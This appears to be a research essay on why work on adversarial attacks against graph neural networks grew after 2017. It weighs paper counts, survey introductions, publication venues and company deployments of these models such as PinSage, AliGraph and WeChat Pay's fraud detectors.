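The number of papers per year rose from 2 to 129 in four years. The annual growth factor was large in the first two years, partly because the count started at only two papers, and it fell every year after that. The largest absolute increase came in 2020, which had 53 more papers than 2019.

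A paper usually takes many months to write and publish, so researchers must have begun many of the 46 papers from 2019 during 2018. Companies' use of GNNs could have set off the growth only if researchers knew about that use, or expected it, by then. Later commercial use could still have contributed to the much larger numbers of papers in 2020 and 2021.

### How far to trust the list

The years are approximate. Ngo and colleagues cite one of Li's own papers, *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, as a 2020 preprint and as a 2023 journal article, while the list has it under 2021. About 150 of the 404 entries are preprints with no journal or conference. At least one paper appears twice, as the 2020 preprint *Query-free Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Graphs* and as a 2022 conference paper with a different title, and both entries link to the same preprint. A few other pairs have nearly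 identical titles and may also be duplicates.

Some entries have little to do with attacks on GNNs. *SAGE* concerns the "attack graphs" that security analysts use to trace an intruder's steps, and *GNNUnlock* uses a GNN to break the protection built into chip designs. The only defence listed for 2018 is a training method for recommendation systems. A growing number of attacks are meant to extract private data from a GNN or copy the model, without causing wrong predictions. They account for five of the 57 attacks in 2021 and seven of the 47 in 2022.

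Some papers are also labelled with the wrong type. GAP, a method for protecting privacy, is listed as an attack, and LinkTeller, a method for recovering private links, is listed as a defence. Such errors could not produce a rise from 11 papers to 129, but together they might account for part of the fall from 129 to 98.

The 2023 figure is useless as a measure of research. Li's last update was on 7 November 2023, and Ecosyste.ms still showed that date in June 2025. The curators had slowed down well before then, since none of the six attacks for 2023 links to a preprint from later than March.

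The fall in 2022 is harder to dismiss, because correcting for publication delay makes it larger. The list often uses the year of the conference, so a paper from 2022 may have been public since 2020. Dating each attack by the earliest preprint or proceedings that the list links to leaves 2021 at about 57 attacks but lowers 2022 from 47 to about 42.

A second list, which Sun, Dou and colleagues kept to accompany their survey, provides a partial check. Ecosyste.ms has a copy that the curators last changed in December 2023. It has 46 attack entries for 2022, compared with Li's 47. Two of the 46 are repeats, and 41 of the other 44 papers are also in Li's list, though Li counts three of them as defences. One of the three missing papers isn't about graphs. The overlap could mean that both lists caught nearly everything in 2022, in which case the fall was real. But the curators may instead have copied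 from each other, or both groups may have been losing interest by then.

Researchers were still publishing after the lists ended, including attacks in 2024, certificates in 2025 and benchmarks in 2026. But there seems to be no published count for those years, so it is unclear whether the yearly number of papers is now above or below its 2021 level.

### Did attack research outgrow GNN research?

If concern about attacks specifically drove the growth, attack papers should have multiplied faster than GNN papers in general. A rough check is possible for the first years.

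Keramatfar, Rafiee and Amirkhani (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks*, searched the publication database Scopus in August 2020 for terms such as "graph neural network" in titles, abstracts and keywords. They found 1,280 documents. The earliest was from 2004, but only 41 were from before 2017, and more than half were from 2019. They put the average growth between 2017 and 2019 at about 447% a year. Read literally, this means that the number of papers multiplied by about 5.5 each year, or by about 4.5 if they meant that each year had 447% as many papers as the year before.

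Over the same two years, Li's list went from 2 papers to 46, which is a yearly factor of

$$\sqrt{46 / 2} \approx 4.8$$

So attack research grew about as fast as GNN research. The comparison is fragile, because a third paper from 2017 would lower the factor to 3.9. But overlooking such a paper would only make attack research look like it grew faster than it did, and even the uncorrected figure is no higher than expected from the growth of GNN research.

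Attack research was also a small part of GNN research. More than 640 of the GNN documents were from 2019, and Li's list has 46 entries for that year, or at most about seven for every hundred GNN documents. The real proportion was probably lower, because 17 of the 46 are preprints, which Scopus would mostly leave out.

Thirteen years of research on GNNs had produced only 41 documents before 2017, and the first attacks were published within about a year of the subject becoming popular. This left little time for companies to adopt the models, run into trouble and tell researchers about it. The timing fits better with researchers who already knew about attacks on image models trying them on the next kind of model that became popular. Still, a researcher could have foreseen commercial use, or heard about it from a colleague at a company, before much was published about it.

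The evidence for later years is thinner because the Scopus search ended partway through 2020. *Scientific Impact of Graph-Based Approaches in Deep Learning Studies* (2022) compared graph-based papers with all deep-learning papers in another database, Web of Science, and found that the graph-based share rose roughly linearly. About 12% of the graph-based papers were from 2019. In Li's list, papers from 2019 make up 16% of the total up to 2021, or 12% of the total up to 2022. If attack research had grown much faster than graph research after 2019, the share from 2019 should have been clearly smaller in Li's list. This is only a rough check, because "graph-based" is a wider category than GNNs and includes older work, which also lowers the 2019 share of the graph-based papers.

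On these figures, the growth of GNN research can explain most of the early growth in attack research. If companies contributed, they may have done so mainly by making GNNs more popular.

### Mostly machine-learning and data-mining conferences

The venues give some idea of who wrote the papers. The table shows the main conferences in Li's list, excluding their workshops where the list separates them.

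| Field | Conferences | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Data mining and the web | KDD 16, WWW 11, ICDM 10, WSDM 10, CIKM 9 | 56 |
| Machine learning | NeurIPS 30, ICLR 11, ICML 10 | 51 |
| Artificial intelligence in general | AAAI 16, IJCAI 7 | 23 |
| Security | CCS 4, USENIX Security 4, IEEE S&P 1 | 9 |

Apart from the preprints, most papers are spread thinly over workshops, journals and smaller conferences. About a dozen of these venues focus on security.

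Leading security conferences published only nine of the 404 papers. Seven of the nine date from 2021 or 2022, after most of the growth had happened, and the other two are the 2017 attack on graph clustering and a paper from 2019. Three of the nine describe ways to extract private data or copy the model, one uses graph learning to protect software installations, and the other five describe attacks of the kind that could help a fraudster avoid detection.

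*Landseer* (2026), a study of machine-learning defences in general, covers 54 works, seven of which come from four leading security conferences (CCS, USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS). None of the 188 defences and certificates in Li's list comes from these conferences. The comparison isn't exact, because *Landseer* covers a selection of works and Li's list aims to be complete.

People who built GNNs or mined graph data probably did most of the work, with security specialists doing little of it. GNN and graph-mining researchers could start on attacks without learning a new field, but they would be less likely to have dealt with actual attackers.

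However, a paper's venue doesn't show who employed its authors. KDD and WWW attract many company researchers, so a KDD paper could easily have come from a company with a fraud problem. Companies had some involvement in GNN research as a whole by 2020. Keramatfar and colleagues found that the ten institutions with the most GNN papers included nine universities and research academies and one company, Tencent, which had 28 papers, compared with 87 for the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

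### Attacks and defences in near balance

For 2017 and 2018, the list has ten papers on attacks and one on defences. For 2019 and 2020 together, it has 53 on attacks and 76 on defences, counting certificates as defences. The two were almost equal in 2021, and there were slightly more attacks in 2022.

Image research had developed in roughly the same order, which weakly supports the idea that graph researchers borrowed their programme from it. The support is weak because any security field might begin this way, since nobody can defend against an attack before someone has thought of it.

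The overall balance in Li's list is more unusual, with 173 attacks and 188 defences, or 0.92 attacks per defence. For comparison, Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers that 16 reviews of AI security cite by their main contribution and counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks per defence. Li's count of defences is probably too high for this comparison, since it includes general training methods, such as *Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations*, whose main purpose isn't to stop attackers.

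Zhang's ratio also depends heavily on the choice of reviews. One review of attacks on models that the attacker can only query cites more than 34 attacks for every defence, while a review of certificates cites about eight defences for every attack. None of the reviews is about graphs.

Part of the difference comes from where the papers appeared. In Zhang's data, security venues published 189 attacks and 90 defences, a ratio of 2.10, while the ratio at AI venues was 1.12. Within AI, the computer-vision conferences published far more attacks than defences, but NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI each had slightly more defences. Most graph papers went to conferences like these four. Li's list has nine attacks and 19 defences or certificates at NeurIPS, and eight attacks and no defences at the leading security conferences. If the subject had developed at security conferences, the mix would probably have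 been different.

Zhang thinks the imbalance between attack and defence papers outside graph research comes from how researchers judge them. An attack needs to succeed only once, against one model, whereas readers expect a defence to hold up against many attacks, including ones designed to break it. The standard for graph defences may have been lower. Wu and colleagues, for example, published a defence without testing it against an attack designed to get around it. If reviewers accepted defences without such a test, a defence paper wasn't much harder to write than an attack paper.

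Zhang also warns against using paper counts to measure industry's interest. Companies have good reasons to protect their models but little reason to publish how they do it. A bank that had hired ten people to defend a GNN against fraudsters might not appear in any of these figures. The lack of papers on defences at security conferences is therefore much stronger evidence about academic security research than about what companies were doing.

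### Attacks on tables of data

Tabular data provide a better test of the industrial explanation, because companies use them even more than graphs. These are ordinary tables, with a row for each customer or payment and a column for each fact about them. Banks, hospitals and security teams have long relied on models for such data. If commercial use attracted researchers to attacks, many of them should have studied attacks on these models.

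For *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) searched four databases in early 2025, followed citations, and kept 53 papers that introduced a new attack on a tabular model. The table shows these papers by the year they first appeared, alongside the attacks in Li's list.

| Year | Attacks on graphs | Attacks on tabular data |
|---|---|---|
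| 2018 | 8 | 1 |
| 2019 | 17 | 5 |
| 2020 | 36 | 7 |
| 2021 | 57 | 12 |
| 2022 | 47 | 8 |
| 2023 | 6 (list incomplete) | 11 |
| 2024 | – | 9 |

From 2018 to 2022, researchers published 165 attacks on graphs and 33 on tables, a ratio of five to one. Industrial use does not easily explain this gap. Fraud detection and credit scoring ran on tables long before anyone used GNNs for them, and applicants who understate their debts are at least as familiar a problem as applicants who acquire respectable contacts to look creditworthy.

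The real gap is probably smaller. Dyrmishi and colleagues used stricter criteria than Li, leaving out studies that only tried existing attacks, and their search required the phrase "tabular data", which papers on spam or network intrusion might not use. Following up citations would have recovered only some of these papers. Even if the true number of papers on tabular data were twice as high, there would still be far more about graphs. A new type of model with open scientific questions seems to have attracted more researchers than an old type with more commercial users.

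Paper counts for both subjects rose until 2021 and were lower in 2022. The tabular figures come from a 2025 search, so their dip can't be due to a curator who stopped updating a list. This makes it more plausible that the graph figures really fell in 2022, and that the two declines had a common cause. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that researchers' interest was moving to large general-purpose models and generative AI. But the tabular count fell only from 12 papers to 8, which could easily be chance. In Zhang's data, attack papers also outnumber defence papers by the widest margin in 2021, but Zhang attributes the later decline to the time reviews take to catch up with recent work.

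At least one neighbouring subject did not slow down. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025), a review of defences that use generative adversarial networks (pairs of models in which one produces fake data and the other is trained to detect it), found 21 papers from 2021, 75 from 2024 and 73 from 2025. Its latest version includes papers up to June 2026. The review's subject is much closer to practical security and has little to do with graphs, so these numbers can't fill the gap after 2023, but they do show that the tabular figures are a poor guide to what happened elsewhere.

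Tabular research was also more closely tied to particular uses. Judging from titles and abstracts, Dyrmishi and colleagues classed nearly half of their 53 papers as being about cybersecurity (19) or finance (5). About a quarter of the papers appeared at security venues, compared with roughly a tenth of the graph attack papers, even counting the smaller venues.

In Li's list, only 7 of the 173 attack titles, and about 18 of all 404 titles, refer to fraud, fake accounts, spam, recommendation, malware or network intrusion. The proportion was 4% or 5% in every year from 2019 to 2022, so the titles show no shift towards these uses as the subject grew. Searching abstracts would no doubt find more, since a title can leave out a commercial connection. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, for example, doesn't mention Dai and colleagues' e-commerce data in its title.

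## The reasons that papers and surveys gave

Readers expect a paper's introduction to give a reason for the research. The introductions to surveys are the most useful, because their writers had read most of the papers and had to tell newcomers why the subject mattered. The survey by Sun and colleagues is especially helpful because its first version dates from December 2018, when only a few teams had attacked GNNs, and its last from October 2022, when there were hundreds of papers.

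### One survey, four years apart

For the first version of their survey, Sun and colleagues found eight papers to review, all about attacks. Three were so new that the survey identifies them only by a conference and a number, and one of these seems from its description to be Metattack. Sun and colleagues knew of no defence system for graph data and promised to add defences as they appeared. They still titled the survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, apparently assuming that defences would follow as they had in image research, whose history the introduction covers before it mentions graph attacks.

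The last version of the survey by Sun and colleagues had nine authors, up from four, and classified 44 works on attacks and 41 on defences, with eight in both groups. Sun and colleagues said research on graphs was "just at the beginning" in 2018 and still "at its infancy" in 2022, although the later introduction also mentions more than a hundred papers from the previous three years. Li's list has 385 entries up to the end of 2022. The survey's later introduction probably dates from around 2020 or 2021 and was not rewritten.

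The stated reason for the research changed just as little. In 2018 Sun and colleagues wrote that "both academia and industry are interested in the robustness of GNNs", robustness being how well a model's predictions hold up when someone alters the data. In the last version they called this interest "significant". Neither version gives a source. There was some evidence for the claim, since Dai and colleagues included people from Ant Financial, but Sun and colleagues didn't mention this. Both versions also describe predictions about individual nodes as the most popular application "in both academia and industry", again without a source. The wording reads more like a stock phrase than a report on what companies were doing.

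Both introductions give only one concrete example of a danger to a graph model, a loan applicant who adds friends to look creditworthy. Both cite Dai and colleagues, who described this as something a criminal could do but did not report that anyone had done it. The introductions also list uses of deep learning where safety or security is at stake, such as self-driving cars and malware detection. None of the four papers cited for these uses in the 2018 version mentions graphs in its title. Two are earlier work by Lichao Sun, one on Android malware and one on recognising phone users by their typing.

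### Loans, online shops and fake followers

In their 2020 survey, Chen and colleagues linked a surge of research to rising concern about the security of graph models. This is the usual explanation, though they didn't say who was concerned. They named social networks, e-commerce and recommendation systems as areas where deep learning on graphs was producing new applications, and cited papers on each. Their typical attacker controls several fake accounts and links them to genuine ones, as a spammer or fraud ring might, but the introduction doesn't mention an actual case.

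*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, from the same year, is more specific. It describes "tremendous concerns" about using GNNs in safety-critical applications such as finance and risk management. In one scenario, fraudsters fake connections to customers with high credit scores and get past a fraud detection model. In the other, spammers create fake followers so that a platform recommends their fake news to more people. The survey gives no source for either, and the first closely resembles the example from Dai and colleagues.

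The survey also gives a second reason, that research on attacks could help GNNs spread to more fields. In that case, the research would come before much of the commercial use. This is a weaker form of the industrial explanation, in which researchers study attacks because they expect or hope that companies will use the models. It is also harder to test, because when a bank first ran a GNN would hardly matter.

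### Trustworthiness, theft and language models

By 2022, research on attacks had also become part of a broader subject called trustworthy graph learning. *A Review of Trustworthy Graph Learning* divides trustworthiness into accuracy, robustness, explainability, fairness and privacy. It describes three threats to robustness: deliberate attacks, accidental errors in the data, and unintended differences between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

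Some of these concerns overlap. The review points out that certain groups of nodes are more vulnerable to attack than others, which is both a fairness problem and a security problem. But most of the concerns would exist without attackers. An applicant refused a loan because of a data error has the same complaint whether or not fraudsters exist. Researchers could therefore have a reason to work on robustness even if nobody ever tried to fool a GNN.

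The review lists self-driving cars, automated loan approval and drug discovery as the uses that worry people, but calls them "upcoming applications". It cites a general review of trustworthy AI for this worry. It mentions PayPal, Amazon and Facebook only as examples of companies that hold different data about the same person and can't easily share it. It also notes a trend towards GNNs in "both academic and industrial communities".

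Researchers also began to study attackers who want a copy of the model. In a model-stealing attack, also called model extraction, the attacker sends queries to a GNN that someone else runs, records the answers, and trains a new model to give the same ones. Industrial use is a stronger reason for studying these attacks than for studying most other attacks on GNNs, because an attacker has no need to steal a model that is freely available.

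*Dagger* (Song, Jia and Palanisamy, 2026) justified its attack on the grounds that training a GNN takes expensive data and expertise, so providers increasingly sell access to a finished model and charge for queries, and a thief can avoid most of the training cost. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave much the same reason and added two examples. Someone who copied a fraud detector could study the copy to find out which transactions get through, and someone who copied a drug company's model could learn about the laboratory results it was trained on.

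The first of these examples connects model theft to the older attacks, because an attacker can use the stolen copy as a surrogate model. A thief can build the copy from the target model's answers, without the training labels that Nettack requires.

Both introductions say that companies already offer GNNs as online services, and *Dagger* calls such services widespread. Neither names a service or gives a source for the claim, and neither mentions a company whose GNN has been stolen. Cloud companies may well sell such services, but these papers don't show how common they are.

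Language models could widen the subject further. Bahi covers systems in which a language model looks up facts in a graph before it answers a question. Someone who could plant a false link in that graph might change the answer without altering the language model, much as the loan applicant changes a prediction without altering the lender's model. Researchers could justify work on such tampering by pointing to the use of language models, even if few companies used GNNs. Bahi calls the evidence that combining language models with graphs is a real break with earlier graph models "suggestive rather than settled".

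### What the introductions offered as evidence

The table lists the uses that each introduction gives as the reason for concern, and the support for the claim. The last column shows whether the introduction names a GNN that a company was running or an attack that someone had carried out for gain.

| Work | Uses that make attacks a concern | Support | GNN in use or real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2018 | Credit scoring | The example from Dai and colleagues | Neither |
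| Sun and colleagues, 2022 | Credit scoring | The same example | Neither |
| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | Social networks, e-commerce, recommendation | Papers on these uses | Neither |
| *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, 2020 | Finance, credit scoring, fake news | None | Neither |
| *A Review of Trustworthy Graph Learning*, 2022 | Self-driving cars, loan approval, drug discovery | A general review of trustworthy AI | Neither |
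| Song and colleagues, 2026 | GNNs sold as online services | Papers on uses of GNNs, none on the services | Neither |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | GNNs sold as online services, fraud detection, drug research | Papers on uses of GNNs, none on the services | Neither |

Such systems may have existed even though these introductions don't name them. Some of the papers they cite may describe GNNs in use, and companies seldom publicise successful fraud. Later in their survey, Chen and colleagues mention two attacks by researchers that came closer to practice, one on a real system that clusters internet domains and one on malware detection with data from Tencent.

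Authors write introductions partly to show reviewers why a paper matters, so the table is good evidence of what they expected reviewers to accept. From 2018 to 2026, they seem to have thought that a plausible use was enough and that nobody would ask for an incident. The uses changed with the topic, from loan applicants to self-driving cars to online services, but the kind of support given for them stayed much the same.

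The reasons given in a paper's introduction are weak evidence of why anyone chose the subject. Two researchers could write identical introductions after starting from different places. One might have worried about fraud for years but had no incident to cite because banks don't publicize them. Another might have started with an attack on image models, tried it on graphs, and added an example about a loan applicant just before the deadline.

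Researchers' earlier work is sometimes more informative than the reasons their papers gave. Bo Li, who worked on every version of the survey by Sun and colleagues, moved from images to graphs, co-writing attacks on image models and then, in 2018, one of the eight graph papers that the first version covers. But Lichao Sun's papers on malware and typing show that he came to the subject with an interest in practical security. Because two of the survey's four authors had such different backgrounds, it would be hard to explain the survey in only one way.

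The authors' affiliations suggest that companies were not directly involved. The survey by Sun and colleagues, the one by Chen and colleagues and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* had 24 authors between them, and only one, Charu Aggarwal of IBM, listed a company. The last two surveys acknowledge public research grants and no company money. Academics can still be interested in industrial problems, and applicants for public grants also have to explain what their work is good for.

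### Fraudsters in the examples, other attackers in the experiments

If worries about fraud had shaped the research, the attackers in the experiments should have resembled fraudsters. A fraudster knows their own accounts and perhaps some of their contacts' accounts, can add links or open new accounts, and wants one particular decision in their favor.

In a 2018 survey, Sun and colleagues wrote that most papers dealt only with white-box attacks and that only Dai and colleagues had considered an attacker limited to queries. Another survey, by Chen and colleagues, separately considered how much the attacker knows about the data. It described perfect knowledge, meaning all the links, features and correct labels, as "impractical but the most common setting in previous studies".

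There is still a good argument for studying such an attacker. Chen and colleagues thought that this attacker could expose weaknesses that a weaker one would miss, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* makes the same case for testing models under the worst conditions. This is sound for a defender, because a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less and can make the same changes. But if an attacker who can see a bank's entire graph can fool its model, a fraudster with three accounts can't necessarily do the same. A successful white-box attack is therefore a reason to want better defences, but it is poor evidence for the dangers described in the papers' introductions.

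*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* lists 14 representative attacks in a table, and only five are black-box. Even a black-box attacker, as the survey defines the term, can see all the links and features and lacks only the training labels and the model's internals, which is more access than any bank customer has. Twelve of the attacks add or delete links or similar facts, one changes labels and features, and only one adds new nodes, as the spammer with the fake followers would.

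The survey's experiments resemble its examples even less. They use poisoning attacks meant to make the model worse in general. Metattack reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83.1% to 38.4%, but it added 981 links and deleted 287 in a graph that had 5,069. This wouldn't help the fraudster or the spammer, who want the model to keep working normally for everybody else, since a lender would soon notice a model that failed on most applicants. Such an attack would suit a saboteur, but the introduction doesn't mention one.

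Chen and colleagues listed 25 attacks and the data each used. Eleven used the citation graphs Cora or Citeseer, and two used the friendships in a karate club and among dolphins. Only three attacked recommendation or malware detection. As Chen and colleagues describe them, all three added fake users or fake apps, while only one of the other 22 attacks added fake nodes. Researchers who started with a particular application seem to have chosen a plausible attacker for it. This is some of the better evidence that industrial uses influenced the research, though it concerns only a small part of that research.

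Chen and colleagues report that, in tests, the 2017 attack on domain clustering failed when attackers had seen only a small part of the network and improved as that part grew. They used this to argue for more research on attackers with little knowledge, and noted that few papers had considered them.

The models are also trained differently. Most papers use the transductive setting, but a lender gets new applicants every day, so its model has to work in the inductive setting, where it handles nodes that weren't in the graph during training. In 2018 Sun and colleagues wrote that few papers studied attacks on node classification in the inductive setting, even though it often occurs in real life. They repeated the remark in the last version of their paper, four years later, and called the inductive setting the most realistic one, but they may not have updated the remark to reflect newer work.

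The surveys also suggested how to make the experiments more realistic. Sun and colleagues proposed basing the attacker's budget on how much a graph normally changes. If customers typically gain two contacts a month, an attack that needs eight in a week will stand out. Chen and colleagues observed that deleting a link is usually harder for an attacker than adding one, although the usual budget counts them equally. They also noted that real data would distort a planned attack. While a fraudster is arranging three links, for example, other customers are adding their own, so the attacker's calculation may no longer hold. Following this advice properly would require records of how a real platform changes from day to day, but most researchers had only a fixed public graph.

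### Newer arguments about realism

Researchers now justify new papers partly by criticizing earlier work for assuming unrealistic attackers. Song and colleagues object that earlier work on stealing GNNs assumes access that "rarely" exists in practice. In that work, the attacker may receive a probability for every class, when a real service might return only a label. The attacker may also send a very large number of queries or know what type of GNN the provider uses. They also checked published code and found that some experiments gave the attacker the whole graph, although the papers described the attacker's access as limited.

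Song and colleagues assume an attacker who gets only labels and can query no more than 5% of the nodes, with just the links among those nodes. On Cora, that is about 135 of 2,708 papers. Each paper in Cora has 3.9 links on average, but if the 135 are a random sample, only about one in twenty of those links leads to another paper in the sample. That leaves an average of 0.2 links per paper, so most of the papers have no neighbours for the GNN to average over. This restriction makes theft much harder, and Song and colleagues designed their method to work under it.

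But the new assumptions are also partly guesses. Song and colleagues say that providers often return only labels, for security and privacy, but they cite no provider. Their attacker also starts with real nodes from the graph used to train the model. An attacker could easily get these if the graph is public, as it is in all their experiments. If the graph is a bank's record of payments, it is hard to see how an attacker would get even 5% of it.

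Zhao and colleagues concluded that stealing a GNN is easy with a medium number of queries. They ran twelve attacks on ten public graphs with five query budgets, the smallest a twentieth of the largest. On a graph of computer products sold by Amazon, copies made with the smallest budget agreed with the original model on between 36% and 73% of the test nodes, depending on the attack. Six related attacks improved quickly up to about half the largest budget, then levelled off. Whether theft is easy in practice therefore depends on how many queries a provider would allow before becoming suspicious, and neither paper includes figures from a provider.

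Bahi's 2026 survey lists robustness among the constraints that decide whether a GNN is adopted, along with fairness, explainability and the ability to cope with changing data. This is close to the 2020 argument that work on attacks would help the models spread. Bahi also finds that companies seldom use the designs at the top of public leaderboards. If that is right, a company may learn little about its own system from tests on a leading research model, even when the attacker is realistic.

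## Companies that used graph neural networks, and their part in the research

In June 2018, a month after Nettack appeared, Pinterest published one of the earliest detailed accounts of a GNN in a large commercial service. Papers from other companies followed, and their dates can be compared with the growth of attack research. Some also hint at whether the company expected anyone to tamper with its graph.

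### Pinterest and Nettack in early 2018

Pinterest users save images, called pins, to collections called boards. *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Ying, He and colleagues, 2018) described PinSage, a GNN that uses the links between pins and boards to recommend more pins. The graph had 2 billion pins, 1 billion boards and 18 billion links. The researchers estimated that it was 10,000 times larger than the graphs in typical applications of graph convolutional networks.

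At that scale, a GNN can't average over every neighbour of every node. PinSage runs short random walks from a pin, counts how often they visit each node, and averages over the 50 or so most visited, giving more weight to those visited more often. The researchers trained the model on a fifth of the boards, then used it to produce an embedding for every pin on the site. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the pin's content and surroundings. To recommend pins to someone looking at one, Pinterest can look up those with the most similar embeddings.

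In a live comparison with recommendations based only on images or text, PinSage raised the share of recommended pins that users saved by 10% to 30%. Ying and colleagues also reported that user engagement rose by 30% to 100% "across various settings", but they gave only the lower range when describing the live test.

Advertisers and spammers had a motive to interfere with the recommendations. Any user could add an unremarkable product to a board full of popular pins in the hope that the model would start recommending the product alongside those pins.

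In VentureBeat's August 2018 article *Pinterest Labs created a graph convolutional network for better pin recommendations*, a spokesperson said Pinterest had been using PinSage for ads since February and for other recommendations since June. PinSage was in use about three months before Nettack appeared, but few people outside the company could have known the details before June, and Nettack's reference list doesn't include PinSage. Both teams presented their papers at KDD 2018, so they were probably working at the same time. Zügner and colleagues wrote only that graph models were "likely to be used" in areas such as the web, where adversaries are common.

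Ying and colleagues at Pinterest wrote that the gains from graph convolutional networks (GCNs) on benchmarks had "yet to be translated to gains in real-world production environments". There was hardly any commercial use when the first attack papers appeared, so they can't have been a response to widespread use.

However, Stephan Günnemann, who co-wrote Nettack, had worked on commercial fraud before he worked on attacking GNNs. He co-wrote a 2016 paper on BIRDNEST, a method for detecting fraudulent ratings, and Nettack's introduction cites it for the remark that fraudsters manipulate online reviews. He had also worked on clustering methods that tolerate errors in a graph's links. His earlier interest in fraud is more convincing as a motive than an example in an introduction. It supports a weaker form of the industrial explanation, in which researchers knew that people cheat online shops and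 expected them to attack the next type of model too.

### Systems in use from 2019 to 2026

Alibaba published papers on two systems in 2019. *AliGraph* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, February 2019) describes a platform on which the company's teams could build and run different GNNs. Alibaba was already using the platform for product recommendation and personalised search. *Spam Review Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Li, Qin and colleagues, August 2019) describes a GNN that finds spam in the comments on Xianyu, Alibaba's app for second-hand goods.

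Google used a GNN for a different purpose, predicting travel times in Google Maps. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She et al., 2021) describes a system that divides roads into stretches of about 20 segments, each segment 50 to 100 metres long, and treats every stretch as a small graph. The GNN predicts how long it will take to drive along a stretch, either now or up to an hour ahead, and Google Maps combines these predictions into an arrival time for the whole route. The older model used linear regression to predict the travel time for each segment separately. The paper also lists earlier GNNs in use at Pinterest, Amazon, Alibaba, Snapchat and Baidu Maps, so at least six companies had one by the summer of 2021.

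*MultiBiSage* (2022), which proposed a successor to PinSage, shows that Pinterest was still using PinSage four years after the first paper on it. *LiGNN* (Borisyuk, He and colleagues, 2024) describes LinkedIn's own system, which used GNNs to recommend posts, jobs, people and ads.

The table covers the five systems with the most detailed accounts. The last column is a judgement about who could gain by tampering with each system, and doesn't mean that anyone has tampered with it.

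| System | Size of the graph | Reported gain | Who might tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinSage, Pinterest, 2018 | 3 billion nodes, 18 billion links | 10–30% rise in the rate at which users save recommended pins | Advertisers, spammers |
| AliGraph, Alibaba, 2019 | 493 million nodes, 6.8 billion links in tests | Scores 4–17% higher than those of competing methods | Sellers who want their products seen |
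| Spam detector, Xianyu, 2019 | 34 million nodes, 37 million links in tests | Share of spam caught rises from 55% to 71% | Spammers |
| Google Maps, 2021 | About 20 nodes per stretch of road | Over 40% fewer badly wrong estimates in cities like Sydney | Few people |
| LiGNN, LinkedIn, 2024 | Up to 100 billion nodes, several hundred billion links | 2% more clicks per ad shown, 0.5% more daily users engaging with the feed | Advertisers, owners of fake profiles |

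The gains aren't comparable, because some were measured in live tests and others on stored data. Four of the five systems had users who could profit by manipulating them, and the company behind Xianyu was already trying to stop such users.

Tampering could be profitable in several more recent deployments. *Grad* (2025) describes a fraud detector tested at WeChat Pay, Tencent's payment service. The detector scored 93.3% on a measure called AUC, compared with 80.3% for the better of two existing models. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fraud case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so guessing would score 50%.

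*Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (2026) is about the same payment service, under its Chinese name. The GNN takes 16 hours to train on eight graphics processors and can then score a million users in under three seconds. This system is the closest of them all to the credit example that Dai and colleagues gave in 2018, but the paper appeared eight years after that example.

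*Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (2026) reports that a GNN raised two measures of how often users made new friends by 16.0% and 11.5% in a two-week live test. Owners of fake accounts would no doubt want such a system to recommend their accounts. *GiGL* (2025) describes Snapchat's GNN software, and *GraphMatch* (2025) describes a GNN for an online marketplace that matches freelancers with jobs. The marketplace adds new job posts to its graph almost immediately, so someone trying to manipulate the results might soon see whether the attempt had worked.

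Academic papers have been slow to cite these newer examples. *ATLAS* (2026), on running very large GNNs on one machine, still cites Pinterest, Alibaba and Google Maps as its evidence that companies use GNNs.

### Which came first

The next table puts the early company systems beside some of the early research on attacks.

| Date | Companies | Attacks and defences |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | | Attack on graph clustering |
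| February 2018 | Pinterest starts using PinSage for ads | |
| May 2018 | | Nettack |
| June 2018 | Paper on PinSage | Attack by Dai and colleagues |
| February 2019 | Paper on AliGraph | |
| March 2019 | | Defence by Wu and colleagues |
| August 2019 | Paper on Xianyu's spam detector | |
| May 2020 | | Pro-GNN |
| August 2021 | Paper on Google Maps | |

The first attacks on GNNs and the first large deployment appeared within a few months of each other. Attack research and industrial use then grew together, with neither clearly ahead.

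Jintang Li's paper list has 13 entries up to the end of 2018 and 158 up to the end of 2020. At the end of 2018, PinSage was the only one of these company systems to have a paper. Google Maps, LinkedIn and the newer payment systems can't explain why the research grew so quickly, because most of their papers came after the years of fastest growth. Pinterest and Alibaba published early enough to have encouraged many of the papers from 2019 and 2020. But GNN research in general was also growing very quickly in those years, which could also explain the increase in attack papers.

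The companies may have started using GNNs earlier than their papers suggest. Pinterest used PinSage for about four months before publishing anything about it. *Grad* compares its detector with a graph-based model that WeChat Pay was already running, and a company can use a model for years without publishing a paper. The publication date matters more for university researchers looking for a topic, though, because few outsiders can get ideas from a secret system. Ant Financial's researchers, however, could have known about their employer's plans for GNNs well before outsiders did, and they co-wrote one of the first two attacks.

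### How false data would reach a company's model

The companies' systems differed in some important ways from the ones in the attack experiments.

Zügner and colleagues based their case for poisoning on the transductive setting, but PinSage was already inductive. Pinterest trained it on part of the graph and applied it to the rest, including pins that users added later. LinkedIn and Xianyu also adapted GraphSAGE, a 2017 design for the inductive setting. A spammer who adds a pin to such a system after training carries out an evasion attack.

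Poisoning would still be possible, because companies retrain their models. *ATLAS* describes daily or weekly retraining as typical, so false links added this week could end up in next week's training data. Xianyu's system also learns from appeals by users whose comments it has removed. A spammer who won an appeal would put a wrong label into the training data, but human experts review the appeals, which makes this harder than changing labels in a public dataset.

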